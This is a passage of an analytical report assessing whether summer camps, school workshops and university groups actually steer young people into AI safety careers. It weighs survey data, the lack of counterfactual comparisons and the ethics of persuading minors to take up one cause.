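Shen wanted ESPR to give attitude more weight relative to ability because the students who already knew these ideas had done best, though he warned that two camps were a small sample. His suggestion is plausible, since a brilliant student who doesn't care about a problem is unlikely to work on it.

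But students who already know the ideas can have the best outcomes without gaining the most from the camp. Suppose 60% of them later become involved, compared with 50% of similar students who stayed at home, while the figures for newcomers are 15% and 2%. The camp then raised the newcomers' rate by 13 percentage points and the others' by only 10, but staff who compared only the 60% and the 15% would conclude that they should choose students who already know the ideas.

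Shen's argument also treats attitude and exposure as nearly the same thing. A generous, curious 16-year-old who has never read a blog about rationality has the attitude but not the exposure, and may have the most to learn. Shen came close to this view after talking to colleagues, and decided that the camp should mainly get more people thinking altruistically. He also guessed that about the same share of students would have responded well no matter whom the staff had picked, in which case choosing by attitude wouldn't help much either.

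Shen ranked the things ESPR might try to measure from easiest to hardest: a student's contribution to camp life, what the student took away, how much better this was than whatever else the student might have done that summer, and the student's eventual effect on the world. His own figures go only as far as the second.

### Traces of the alumni

SPARC has offered roughly 450 places since 2012. Its funding appeal on Manifund mentions alumni who have founded highly valued companies and published notable research, but doesn't name or count them. If 2% of those who attended worked in AI safety, that would be about nine people. A short list of successful alumni therefore wouldn't show whether the camp had changed several careers or none.

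Only a few named cases are public:

- **AlphaSheets.** Davey reported in 2018 that some SPARC alumni interested in AI had founded this company, which made programmable spreadsheets for finance that were less prone to error. Others were leading a "hacker house" in Silicon Valley.
- **Ofer Grossman**, another SPARC alumnus in Davey's article, had joined the camp's staff.
- **Evan Chen**, who also returned to SPARC as a counsellor, thought that what students learned there depended largely on what already mattered to them.
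- **Owen Shen**, later on ESPR's staff, wrote that its 2016 pilot had drawn him further into effective altruism and rationality.

These accounts are believable, but three of the four people or groups who gave them were unusually close to the organisers or wrote about the camp because they valued it. None describes a student who went from a camp to a job in AI safety, at a company building more capable AI, or at a trading firm. Some of SPARC's current staff work at such places, but SPARC hasn't said whether any of them were once its students.

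A full count would have to list these destinations separately, because people disagree about which of them are successes. SPARC's founders wanted thoughtful people to become AI researchers, so they might be glad to see an alumnus at a leading AI company. Someone who thinks such companies are moving too fast might conclude that the camp had contributed to the problem its founders were worried about. It is easier to say that a job in trading isn't a success for AI safety, unless the alumnus gives much of the money away. The trading firms that sponsor SPARC probably hope to hire some of its students, and a count would show whether those firms had gained more from the camp than AI safety had.

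Open Philanthropy, the main funder, didn't publicly ask for such a count. When it made its 2016 grant to SPARC, it listed five follow-up questions about the new logistics manager's work and supervision, how much time the manager saved the instructors, and corporate fundraising, but none about what the students went on to do.

It is early to say where Atlas Fellows will end up, since a fellow who was 17 in the summer of 2022 is now about 21. The clearest judgement of the programme is still that of its founders, who concluded that it had helped young people less than they had hoped.

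### What a survey of people in the field can tell

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who were working, or might work, on problems it considered important for the long-term future. It chose people it expected to do a lot of good and asked what had most increased their positive impact, first in an open question and then with a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion groups.

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure. CFAR, which sponsored both SPARC and ESPR at the time, did well on some measures. But Open Philanthropy attributed this to CFAR's main workshops and its support for two programmes at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and did not mention the camps. Open Philanthropy has said elsewhere that several respondents found SPARC or ESPR helpful, without saying how many.

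This is weak evidence against the camps. SPARC had taught only about 240 students by the end of 2019, many of them still at university, and the rankings did not adjust for an organisation's size or cost. Respondents were also inconsistent about what had influenced them. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named a top influence that they had not mentioned in their answer to the open question, and ranked it above influences they had mentioned.

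The age at which respondents first encountered these ideas is more informative. Open Philanthropy found that half had encountered effective altruism or related ideas by the age of 20, and 27% by 18. Only one seems to have done so in a secondary school class. So about three-quarters of respondents found the ideas after the age at which the camps recruit, and still ended up working on the problems or considering it. Some teenagers who miss a camp will presumably do the same, and for them a camp would only have brought their careers forward by a few years.

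Many respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey would have liked to hear the ideas earlier. When asked the best age to hear them, they gave an average answer of about 16. Open Philanthropy recognised that people who are now committed may overestimate how receptive they were when younger, but still found the answers encouraging for work with high schools.

### School workshops with almost no follow-up

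Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) worked with ordinary school classes instead of selected students. It taught the main ideas of effective altruism, including the risk of human extinction, and wasn't specifically about AI. In 2018 its instructors gave 106 workshops to 2,580 people, mostly at high schools around Vancouver. Just over half the students had a single session of about 80 minutes, and the rest usually had three.

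SHIC surveyed students before and immediately after its longer workshops. According to SHIC's *Students for High-Impact Charity* (2018), students rated their agreement with various statements on a six-point scale and picked the two factors they thought most important in choosing a charity. Bullock and Low's *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* reported small but statistically significant improvements on most questions. Students may have been giving the answers they thought the instructors wanted. SHIC emailed 388 students three months later to find out whether the changes had lasted, but only 37 started the survey.

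Students' attendance was more revealing than what they wrote. SHIC sent 508 invitations to an advanced workshop. Seventeen students expressed interest and five came. Two of the five returned for the next workshop, on a cold, wet Sunday morning in December. SHIC had called continued engagement its most important measure, and it suspended its workshops in 2019.

One reader objected that SHIC had failed to prove an effect, which is different from proving that there was none. Baxter Bullock, a co-founder, made a similar point in *High school EA outreach*, arguing that programmes judged on short-term evidence are "probably doomed to fail regardless of actual impact". They are right about careers, which SHIC had no way to observe. But if an 80-minute workshop had set students on a new path, they would probably have shown some interest in another workshop. Only about 1% of those invited came, though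 some may not have read the email or had a way to get there.

Success stories can overstate a programme's effect, because some participants might have taken the same path without it. SHIC's staff described four students who were still in touch after an earlier version of the programme, in which teenagers ran clubs for their classmates. Two had been interested in effective altruism before they found SHIC, and a third would probably have discovered it anyway. Only the fourth was unlikely to have come across it otherwise, and that student hoped to work in global health.

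SHIC could have run a randomised trial at little extra cost. *Did you know that Economics is not only about money?* (Padilla-Angulo, Jorrat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short talk made Spanish pupils more interested in economics. It used a cluster-randomised design, assigning whole groups at random instead of individuals, so that pupils who heard the talk wouldn't sit beside pupils who weren't meant to hear it. SHIC could have drawn lots to decide which classes got the workshop first, then surveyed the others while they waited.

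In the same review, Brenton Mayer of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in 2019 that he didn't know what SPARC's data showed, but that strong results would probably persuade him that very targeted work with high school students was worthwhile. Seven years later, SPARC doesn't seem to have published any such results.

### Leaf's comparison with rejected applicants

Leaf, which began in Britain, helps able teenagers explore how to do good. Its 2023 summer camp is the nearest thing to a controlled test of a programme like SPARC. Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) describes a one-week residential course, followed by mentoring, for students aged 15 to 18. Beforehand, Leaf's director doubted that the programme would be worth its high cost, mainly because it might not attract truly exceptional people, or they might not stay interested in doing good.

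Leaf had 755 applicants for about 50 places, more than four times as many as the year before, and its director thought they were stronger too. He worked with a researcher, Michael Noetel, to compare the students Leaf had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. They surveyed both groups three months after the camp and adjusted for differences between them.

Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes the result as disappointing. The director saw some evidence of positive changes, but less than he had hoped for given the cost. He guessed that the camp had been only about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's, despite its better applicants, and stopped planning residential programmes.

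He had reason to want a better result, which makes his conclusion more credible. But the study wasn't randomised, and Leaf did not publish the effect sizes or the number of respondents. Three months is also too soon to tell what careers participants will end up in. Even if all 50 participants and 50 rejected applicants had answered, the survey could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 5% to 24% in the share planning a particular career.

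Leaf moved to online courses, which it evaluated more leniently. Most participants in the 2024 courses said they had changed their career plans and their views on the world's most important problems, but there was no comparison group, and teenagers often change their plans. In late 2023, students on one online course reported changes to their university and career plans about as often as students at the summer camp had. If the camp's benefits looked smaller when its participants were compared with rejected applicants, the online courses' benefits might too.

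The stronger argument for the online courses is that they are so cheap they can be worthwhile even if they change very few careers. One round in 2024 cost about £30,000, or £250 for each student who completed the most intensive version.

Leaf now reaches many newcomers. Half of the students it selected in winter 2026 reported no contact in the previous three months with effective altruism or several related sources, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such material. If some of them later work on AI safety, Leaf is more likely to have influenced that choice than ESPR was with students who were already interested.

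### Non-Trivial's accomplished alumni

Non-Trivial runs free online programmes in which teenagers research a problem they think is important. In its 2024 review, it reported that alumni had helped write a United Nations report and had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had surveyed 454 former participants, and 164 (36%) replied. Some promising alumni credited the programme with helping them have more impact, but Non-Trivial didn't say how many.

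Non-Trivial's fundraising page states, under the heading "Proven outcomes", that 57% of alumni attend an Ivy League or top-ten university. That figure probably comes from the review, in which about 48 of the 85 fellows who reported a university place had got into one of these. The fellows' average SAT score in the same review was about 1560, slightly above Harvard's average of 1550. Students with such scores often get into famous universities, so the 57% figure mostly reflects whom Non-Trivial admits.

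The review also gives figures for 2024 finalists, who took a less intensive programme. Twenty per cent of them (about 4 of 20) had places at these universities, compared with 43% of that year's fellows (about 16 of 37). The finalists are an imperfect comparison group because they also had lower SAT scores, and both groups were small.

Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker for Non-Trivial wrote that the foundation's estimates put the programme above its funding bar for this kind of work. Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding high school programmes anyway. The exit grants to SPARC and FABRIC are therefore less likely to mean that the funder judged the camps to have failed.

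Non-Trivial has since come under the same nonprofit as Leaf, and the two have started a count of where their alumni end up, which the camps lack. By autumn 2026, they had mapped the paths of more than 500 recent alumni. More than 40 alumni had been staff, organisers or fellows at organisations connected with effective altruism or AI safety, including MATS and Redwood Research. If all 40 are among the 500, that is about 8%. The share in AI safety must be smaller, because the 40 include people in biosecurity and at student effective altruism groups. The 500 are probably not typical of all alumni, since those who stay in touch or have public profiles are easier to trace.

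None of these programmes has published a randomised trial of its effect on careers, but Non-Trivial is large enough to run one. In early 2026 it accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants to its introductory research programme, and its application includes a scored puzzle test. If it assigned 430 of those places by lottery among applicants with similar scores, and tracked 430 who lost the lottery, it could detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who later enter AI safety from a single round.

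## Where do university group members end up?

Many people who work in AI safety credit a university group with helping them get there. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of people working, or likely to work, on catastrophic risks, a quarter named a university group among the four most important influences on their career. But hardly any groups have published how many of their members found work in the field, and the best count, from Georgia Tech, covers one unusually good year.

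### How people in the field divided the credit in 2020

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey has little information about the summer camps but much more about groups. Open Philanthropy says it invited 242 people whom advisers had recommended, and 217 replied, receiving $200 each. Many respondents worked on AI or planned to, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism movement.

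Respondents rated how much each of 34 influences had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy scored "slightly helped" as 1 point, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, and subtracted points for hindrances on the same scale. Presumably using this measure, Bergal and Zabel reported that effective altruism groups received 6–7% of the credit respondents gave to sources connected with the movement. Student groups received between two-thirds and three-quarters of that, or about 4–5% of the total.

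That is more than it sounds, because respondents spread their credit widely. An equal split among 34 influences would give each just under 3%, and no influence received more than 10% of the points. Open Philanthropy also found that 155 of the 217 respondents had had some contact with a group.

The groups' rank depended on how the foundation asked the question. When respondents described the main influences on their lives in their own words, local and student groups came first or tied for first among the 34. When respondents chose from the list, groups came fourth or seventh. People choosing from a list can be reminded of help they had forgotten, but they can also pick organisations because they like them. An organisation didn't need many mentions to come first in the open question. The Centre for Effective Altruism came third in the unweighted count, although fewer than 16 people had listed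 it.

Rethink Priorities, a separate organisation, found something similar in its broader *EA Survey 2020*, where 25.6% of respondents cited effective altruism groups as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good. Groups ranked fourth, behind personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and GiveWell.

### The 2023 survey

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start new groups, supports its case with Open Philanthropy's second survey, from 2023. It accurately describes university groups as "the single most common career influence" in that survey. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to list, without prompting, the four influences most important to their current career path. The figures below are out of 329 people.

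| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| MATS, under its earlier name | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |

University groups lead 80,000 Hours by only 16 people, which could easily be chance. The lead also depends on how the foundation sorted the answers, since "university groups" combines many separate clubs and 80,000 Hours is one organisation. But the groups' total is large enough that neither point much affects the main finding that groups mattered to many of these people, or at least that they thought so.

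The foundation found respondents informally, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and respondents knew a major funder of such work was asking. Both facts probably raised the groups' share. Respondents included staff at AI companies and research organisations, and promising people early in their careers, so some of the 82 may not have had a job in the field yet.

The Atlas figure is surprisingly high for a programme that taught 111 students in its first summer. Some of the six may have been instructors, because the camps also employed young adults who were still deciding what to do. Even if only two or three were fellows, Atlas would compare well with university groups for its size, though not necessarily for its cost.

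Neither survey provides much evidence about today's AI safety groups. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose estimated that most of the influences recorded in the 2020 survey occurred between 2015 and 2018, and the 2023 survey mainly covered 2020 to 2022. Most of the groups people named in the 2020 survey were about effective altruism in general. Students at Harvard, Stanford and Georgia Tech started their AI safety groups in 2022, and Open Philanthropy found that after first hearing about these ideas, people typically took two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. The surveys are therefore good evidence about an earlier kind of group, whose members joined to talk about doing good and only later chose AI.

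### Counting the students who went elsewhere

Rose warned that the 2020 survey was "primarily data about success stories". It left out students who attended a few meetings and lost interest, and those whom a group put off. A survey of people in the field therefore can't show how many students a group has to reach to gain one recruit. That number is

**Students per additional recruit = *N* ÷ (*E* × *c*)**

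where *N* is the number of students who joined, *E* the number who later entered the field, and *c* the share of those who would not have entered without the group.

The 82 people in the 2023 survey provide a partial figure for *E*. If the groups they named had enrolled 2,000 students in total, there would be one such person for every 24 members, and if the groups had enrolled 20,000, one for every 244. The survey results would be the same in either case. If half of the 82 would have entered the field anyway, the number of members per person doubles to 49 and 488.

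Career stories have the same limitation, though they show how a group can change someone's path. Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard AI Safety Team's reading group as a student and made most of his close friends there. At one of its retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, did the programme at Redwood, took time off from university and stayed on as an employee. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, started with a weekly dining-hall discussion of seven to ten Harvard students, who kept urging him to apply for things. Both think the group probably made a difference. But a member of the foundation's staff chose these stories because the people in them were doing good work, and nobody has collected stories from members of the same groups who went into unrelated careers.

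Training programmes could fill part of this gap by asking every applicant, including those they reject, whether they have belonged to a university group. MATS does not appear to have published a figure for this, and no outside evaluator appears to have followed a group's members from their first meeting into work.

### What the groups have counted

*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, has the most detailed figures. The organisers reported more than 15 members in AI safety roles, in what they called an "outlier year". The table shows their figures alongside those for the Harvard and MIT groups in autumn 2022 and for ML Safety Scholars, an online summer course run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

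| Stage | Georgia Tech, 2025–26 | Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | ML Safety Scholars, summer 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 359 | More than 230 | More than 450 |
| Joined | About 169 accepted | About 130 | About 104 |
| Finished the course | About 100 (59%) | About 60 still attending near the end (46%) | 63 (61%) |
| Did research | Six projects; no headcount | 20 in a mentored programme | Optional final project; no headcount |
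| Found a role | More than 15 | No count | No count |

The Georgia Tech totals combine technical and policy courses over two semesters, so someone who applied twice counts twice. The number who finished is an estimate based on the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's report that technical groups ended at about 50% of their original size and policy groups at about 85%. If everyone it accepted turned up, roughly 63 of 126 technical students and 37 of 43 policy students would have finished.

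Harvard and MIT had a similar gap between subjects. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, 14 of the 15 people who started the AI governance courses were still attending, compared with fewer than half of those in the technical course. Policy courses may attract people who have already decided they are interested. At Georgia Tech, 28% of those accepted for policy were not students, compared with 12% for the technical course.

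Fifteen members of Georgia Tech's group have found a role in AI safety, equal to 15–30% of its 50 to 100 active members, 9% of the 169 students in its course, or 4% of applicants. Some of the 15 joined in earlier years or never took the course, and none of these percentages is the chance that a student who signs up will end up working in AI safety. The organisers describe three "major success stories" that came from personal conversations. In one, an organiser had dinner with Parv Mahajan and recruited him to help run the group within a week. Mahajan later completed the Astra fellowship and became chief of staff at METR. In another, Glenn Matlin, the doctoral student who recruits researchers from the group, went on to MATS.

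The chance for undergraduates is even less clear, because the organisers did not say how many of the 15 were undergraduates. Only about 70 of the 169 people accepted were undergraduates. The rest were master's students, doctoral students and people outside the university, who may be closer to being employable.

They counted "paid fellowships & full-time roles", so a summer fellowship counts as much as a permanent job. Their longer list of members' opportunities also includes the part-time research programme SPAR, grants, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Georgia Tech names the RAND Corporation and the Horizon Institute for Public Service among the places alumni have gone. Counting paid fellowships is reasonable, because someone outside the group chose the student over other applicants. But fellowships end, and a student who completes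 two in a year could easily appear in two groups' totals or in two years of the same group's totals.

Participants had much more trouble finding something useful to do after the course than finishing it. The organisers mentored teams of course graduates on six research projects, but expected only two of the projects to produce anything publishable. Participants said they lacked time. The organisers also encouraged people to pick a possible mentor from SPAR's list and spend a week or two on an idea, but none continued independently afterwards. About 40 people joined groups to learn research engineering. Only two still work with the organisers, who have ended the scheme.

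Stanford's organisers had seen the same problem earlier, in the university's effective altruism group. Stanford AI Alignment's *The Tree of Life* describes a "big gap" among that group's committed members between deciding that AI was the most pressing problem and feeling able to do anything about it. Some of the organisers then set up a separate AI group in 2022. Like the AI groups at Harvard and MIT, it does not appear to have published a count of members' later jobs.

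Claims about how fast members find work vary. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative says it is "not uncommon" for top students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months, but does not say how many have done so. An organiser at the University of Chicago estimated three years or more for a very junior student. Both may be right, since they describe students at different levels.

### The 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars

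ML Safety Scholars, a course separate from the university groups, taught many of the same students and kept better records. Woodside, who managed it, reports that it lasted ten weeks and took 30 to 40 hours a week. Graduates received up to $4,500. Of the 63 graduates, half were in their first or second year of university that autumn. About 11 were just starting their degrees, so they must have taken the course around the time they left school.

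"Graduate" here means someone who passed nearly all the assignments, whether or not they got a job. Many of those who dropped out had assumed the advertised hours were exaggerated, and eight had plagiarised. Women's odds of leaving were 5.5 times men's (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12).

All 63 graduates answered a final survey, because the Center for AI Safety required it before paying them. Of these, 44 (70%) said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The 41 people who left the course did not answer. If none of them came to see AI safety as more important, the share among everyone who started would be 42%.

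Ninety per cent of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two-thirds had read a book on AI safety, so they were also far from a random group of students. First- and second-year students were more likely than older ones to say the course had made them feel suited to the work. This is some reason to reach students early, but older students may just have had a better idea of what the work involves.

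Most graduates said they could not or would not have taken part without the stipend. Stipends for the 63 students cost up to about $284,000. If six of them entered the field because of the course, that would be about $47,000 for each of the six, before paying any staff. Woodside wrote that the real test would be a survey of what students were doing the following spring. The Center for AI Safety does not appear to have published one. Most of the graduates will have finished their degrees by now, so the center could find out quite cheaply what they went on to do.

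### Why similar universities get such different results

Respondents to the 2020 survey named 66 groups, but the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points given to groups. When Open Philanthropy weighted respondents by how much good it expected their careers to do, the four universities' share rose to 53%. With or without the weighting, these four received roughly four-fifths or more of the points for groups at the world's top 15 universities.

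Zabel took these differences between leading universities as a sign that organisers matter a great deal, and used this to argue for paying them more. That may be right, but there are other explanations. The four groups were older than many of the others, some of which began in 2016 or later, so their members had had more time to start careers. Some respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and students who found groups are usually keen already. The advisers also recommended people they knew, which favours universities whose graduates they already worked with. And the numbers for a single group were so small that one person who answered "helped a lot" could outweigh three who answered "helped".

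Universities also differ in the students they admit. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) found that 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with about 15% in a broader survey of people in effective altruism. Members of any group at such a university have a better chance of getting competitive jobs, whatever the group does.

MIT illustrates how a university's success can differ from its group's success. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, compared with about 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge. But MIT had only around 4,500 undergraduates, while the other two had about 12,000 each. MIT's students were therefore more than twice as likely to appear in the survey, with roughly 3.4 respondents per 1,000 undergraduates against 1.4 at Oxford or Cambridge, although the groups at Oxford and Cambridge received far more credit.

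Rose concluded that there might be room to achieve much more at universities such as MIT and Princeton. If so many suitable people come from MIT with little help from a group, a better group might find even more. But perhaps MIT students who are inclined to work on these problems already enter the field without a group's help, in which case a better group would mostly get credit for people who would have entered anyway. The survey can't distinguish between these two possibilities, which have opposite implications for where Kairos should spend its money.

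Comparing groups with similar students is more informative. The Harvard and MIT groups used the same curriculum in 2022, and both universities admit exceptional students. But the MIT group lost more students, which suggests that how a group is run does matter, at least for keeping students on a course.

Georgia Tech's good year is harder to explain. Its students can't have changed much in 12 months. The organisers give most of the credit to spending time on a few exceptional people and to personal conversations (they now have about four a week with newcomers). But the field was also offering more paid fellowships, and some of the success could be luck. If 50 groups each placed ten members in an average year, about four of them would place 15 or more in any given year by chance, and those four would be the most likely to write about it.

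The organisers also observed that almost everyone in the group who had completed a competitive fellowship, or was likely to work in AI safety long-term, had expressed interest early on. They treat this as a reason to concentrate on people who show early interest. But as with ESPR's best students, these people may have the best outcomes without benefiting most from the group. An earlier Georgia Tech account, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, reports that about half of those who submitted a project to the group's hackathon track went on to take the introductory course or become engaged members, though many of them might have joined anyway.

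Tracking the group's rejected applicants could help settle this. In autumn 2025, the Georgia Tech group accepted about 80 of 244 applicants. The organisers called their selection "noisy" and thought they had missed several great people for lack of space. They could check how many of the roughly 160 applicants they turned away went into AI safety anyway. Kairos supports groups at dozens of universities and could ask them all to keep the same records, which would make the comparison much more informative.

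## Is it wrong to steer minors toward one cause?

Even if complete records showed that many participants in the camps and university groups went on to work in AI safety, critics could still object to how the programmes had persuaded them. The objection is strongest against camps that take 16-year-olds and advertise something broader than AI safety, and weakest against university groups, whose members are mostly adults and join a club with AI safety in its name.

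### The objection to ESPR in 2017

In his review of the 2017 camp, Shen wrote that he had come to see its purpose as getting more people to think altruistically, with effectiveness and rationality as "merely nice-to-haves". This alarmed one reader. Years earlier, as a Christian, the reader had helped at children's holidays that combined activities such as computer programming with religious teaching, and had been uncomfortable that many of the team saw the holidays mainly as a way to make converts.

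The reader argued that ESPR had offered to help students think more clearly, so if its real purpose was to change their ethics or draw them into a movement, it was bringing them to the camp under false pretences. The staff could hope that students would become more altruistic, but they shouldn't organise the camp around that hope. The reader liked effective altruism and wanted more people to take it up, but objected that a good result is not always a proper aim. A chemistry teacher might be delighted if her pupils came to share her politics, but she shouldn't plan her lessons around that.

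The reader also argued that if a rationality camp could become a recruitment drive for effective altruism, then with different staff it could become one for the Roman Catholic Church. Anyone who would object to recruiting for the Church, the reader said, should also object to recruiting for effective altruism.

Shen replied that several colleagues had raised the same concerns at the camp and resisted pushing an agenda. He thought students had therefore mostly got what ESPR advertised, apart from a little direct promotion by visiting speakers. He said he had mainly wanted to be a good counsellor and hadn't tried hard to sell anything. But he conceded that it was bad to say a camp is about one thing and make it about another, and that ESPR shouldn't fully act on the aims in his review. He also disowned an argument he had described in the review, that someone should make sure the smartest people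 have good ethics because they will make the most important discoveries.

This only partly reassured the reader, because the students' protection had depended on who happened to be on the staff. If more of them had shared Shen's original aims, the camp might have focused on recruiting. The reader wanted ESPR to make good teaching its explicit goal, and predicted that a recruiting camp would be self-defeating because staff who disliked recruiting would leave, able students would notice and stay away, and only people who already agreed would come.

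ESPR is still running nine years later, but that doesn't refute the prediction, which was about a kind of camp that, by Shen's account, his colleagues prevented. The reader acknowledged that Shen was probably attracting criticism partly because he had been so candid. Organisers elsewhere may have had similar hopes and kept quiet about them.

Shen also had a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on honesty. He had become unsure how far the ideas of effective altruism and rationality were correct, and thought it would be useful for people with similar values to explore other directions. If recruiters might be wrong about the best cause, students who are free to explore could help find a better one.

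### Does a camp close off a child's future?

The best-known argument against deciding children's lives for them is the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 proposal that children have a "right to an open future". Adults have rights, such as choosing a religion, that young children can't yet use. Feinberg argued that other people hold these rights in trust for the child and can violate them in advance. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes his analogy of a two-month-old baby who can't yet walk down the street. Cutting off the baby's legs would already violate its right to walk there.

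Feinberg applied this to a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court sided with Amish parents who had taken their children out of school after eighth grade, at 13 or 14, although Wisconsin required them to attend until 16. According to *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014), Feinberg did not go so far as to call the decision wrong, but thought the court had paid too little attention to the children's interest in choosing their own vocation.

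A ten-day camp limits a student's future far less than losing two years of school. It may even widen their choices, since few schools mention AI safety as a career. The greater danger comes from decisions the student makes afterwards. A pupil in England who drops chemistry at 16 to fit in more mathematics will find it hard to study medicine later, while one who takes a mathematics degree can still enter many careers. By Feinberg's standard, a camp should be more cautious about advising students to give up options than about introducing them to new ones.

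Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that no upbringing can avoid steering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, she thought that encouraging a child towards one option always closes others, if only because time is limited. People also disagree about which futures are open. An outsider sees that an Amish child has no prospect of becoming a doctor, while an Amish parent sees a choice between farming, blacksmithing and woodwork. Mills preferred to ask which options adults encourage and discourage. She also thought Feinberg put too much weight on a child's future relative to the present. That criticism applies equally to funders who think of a 16-year-old mainly as a possible researcher in 2035.

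William Galston raised a similar objection, and Murdoch replies that Feinberg never denied that parents shape their children. Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values, and said their intimacy and affection with the child gave them a "privileged position." Camp staff have known a student for only a few days, so they can't claim the same standing. Parents can give the staff some of it by agreeing to the camp, but only if they know what the staff intend to teach.

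Millum thinks the right to an open future is little help in cases like these. If it means keeping as many options open as possible, it has absurd results. A mother who moved cities for a better job would violate her son's right if his new school offered no music lessons. If it means keeping only a reasonable range of options open, someone has to say which ones matter, and Feinberg doesn't do so in his argument. Millum goes further in *No right to an open future* (2025), arguing that there is no such distinctive right. Justified claims about it rest on the child's interests or on other, less controversial rights.

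In his earlier paper, Millum also explains why influencing what a child wants is not in itself a violation. Adults have no right to stop other people from changing their preferences, so nobody can hold such a right in trust for a child. Whether the influence is wrong depends on the method. Hypnotising a man without his consent so that he stops wanting whisky is wrong, but explaining the evidence that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer is fine. Some older children can already make decisions for themselves, so adults have the same kind of reason not to manipulate them as not to manipulate one another. Millum's other example of manipulation is a car salesman who uses hidden sales techniques, much like the salesman in ESPR's class on rhetoric. That class may make ESPR's students unusually good at noticing if the staff use similar techniques on them.

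This is a better way to judge the camps. They directly close off few of the students' options, so the case against them depends mostly on how they persuade students and whether they are open about trying to persuade them.

### What would make it indoctrination?

People often call teaching "indoctrination" simply because they dislike its content, according to *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Philosophers have looked for neutral criteria instead. Ranalli's *Indoctrination* (2022) sorts their theories by content, method and outcome, while other philosophers look at the teacher's aim.

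| What matters | Teaching is indoctrination if | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The teacher tries to stop students reflecting on a belief | A well-meaning teacher can do the same damage |
| Method | The teacher gets students to believe something without letting them weigh it rationally | Indoctrinators often teach arguments, and rebuttals to objections |
| Content | The teacher presents an ideology as correct | Ordinary lessons in favour of democracy would count |
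| Result | Students end up holding a belief dogmatically, or for reasons other than evidence | Being dogmatic about a round Earth seems harmless |

ESPR would probably pass the aim test. Shen wanted students to join a movement, but he doesn't seem to have wanted them to stop thinking about whether it was right. The camp also teaches students how to revise their beliefs, which makes this kind of indoctrination harder. ESPR does less well on the content test, because effective altruism combines values with claims about the world and could count as an ideology. But much of what schools do would also fail that test, so failing it means little.

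In *Educating Reason* (1988), Harvey Siegel accepts that adults must give small children beliefs before the children can understand the reasons for them. He argues that this needn't be indoctrination if the adults later help the children hold those beliefs on the basis of evidence, and give them up if the evidence is poor. This excuse for teaching beliefs before reasons is much weaker at a camp for 16-year-olds, who can follow the reasons straight away.

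Hand (2018) argues in *Moral education and indoctrination* that if students end up unable to think for themselves, it matters little whether anyone intended it. He is replying to John White, who had proposed that an indoctrinator must be trying to prevent reflection. Hand also argues that a teacher can't use evidence alone to persuade students of something that reasonable people dispute, because the evidence isn't decisive. The teacher must add manipulation or psychological pressure, and he thinks beliefs acquired that way are hard to correct later. In *Does indoctrination still matter?*, Hand (2025) also rejects the views that indoctrination is impossible, unavoidable or desirable.

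Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds a gap in this argument. Evidence can be good enough to make a belief reasonable without making it unreasonable to disagree. A teacher could then convince students with honest reasons, without needing to pressure them. Tillson seems right. An instructor could persuade a student in one good conversation that AI is the world's most pressing problem, and the student might hold that belief as rationally as any other.

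But a camp also influences students in less deliberate ways. Tillson describes "micro-directivity", such as nodding at one student's comment, raising an eyebrow at another's, or saying "we believe" where "I believe" would be more accurate. Students at SPARC or ESPR live for ten days with instructors they probably admire, and they could learn which opinions impress the staff without anyone arguing for those opinions.

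Students can find it hard to give up what they learned from people they trust, even if nobody manipulated them. In *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, Tillson makes this point about religious families, where beliefs, habits and attitudes support one another. Something similar could happen to a student whose closest friends, career plans and moral outlook all come from the same community, because doubting one part would mean risking the rest.

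A camp could check its results by asking alumni a year later what the best argument against working on AI safety is and what would change their minds. If most could name no serious objection, the staff should worry. Good answers wouldn't prove that students had reasoned freely, though, since indoctrinators also teach objections in order to rebut them.

### Which claims should a camp teach as true?

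In 2008, Hand proposed the "epistemic criterion" for deciding when a teacher should try to persuade students. Under this criterion, teachers should teach known answers as true and correct students who believe claims known to be false. When the evidence leaves a question open, teachers should explain the claims worth taking seriously without trying to make students believe or disbelieve them. Hand reviewed the objections to the criterion in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends it.

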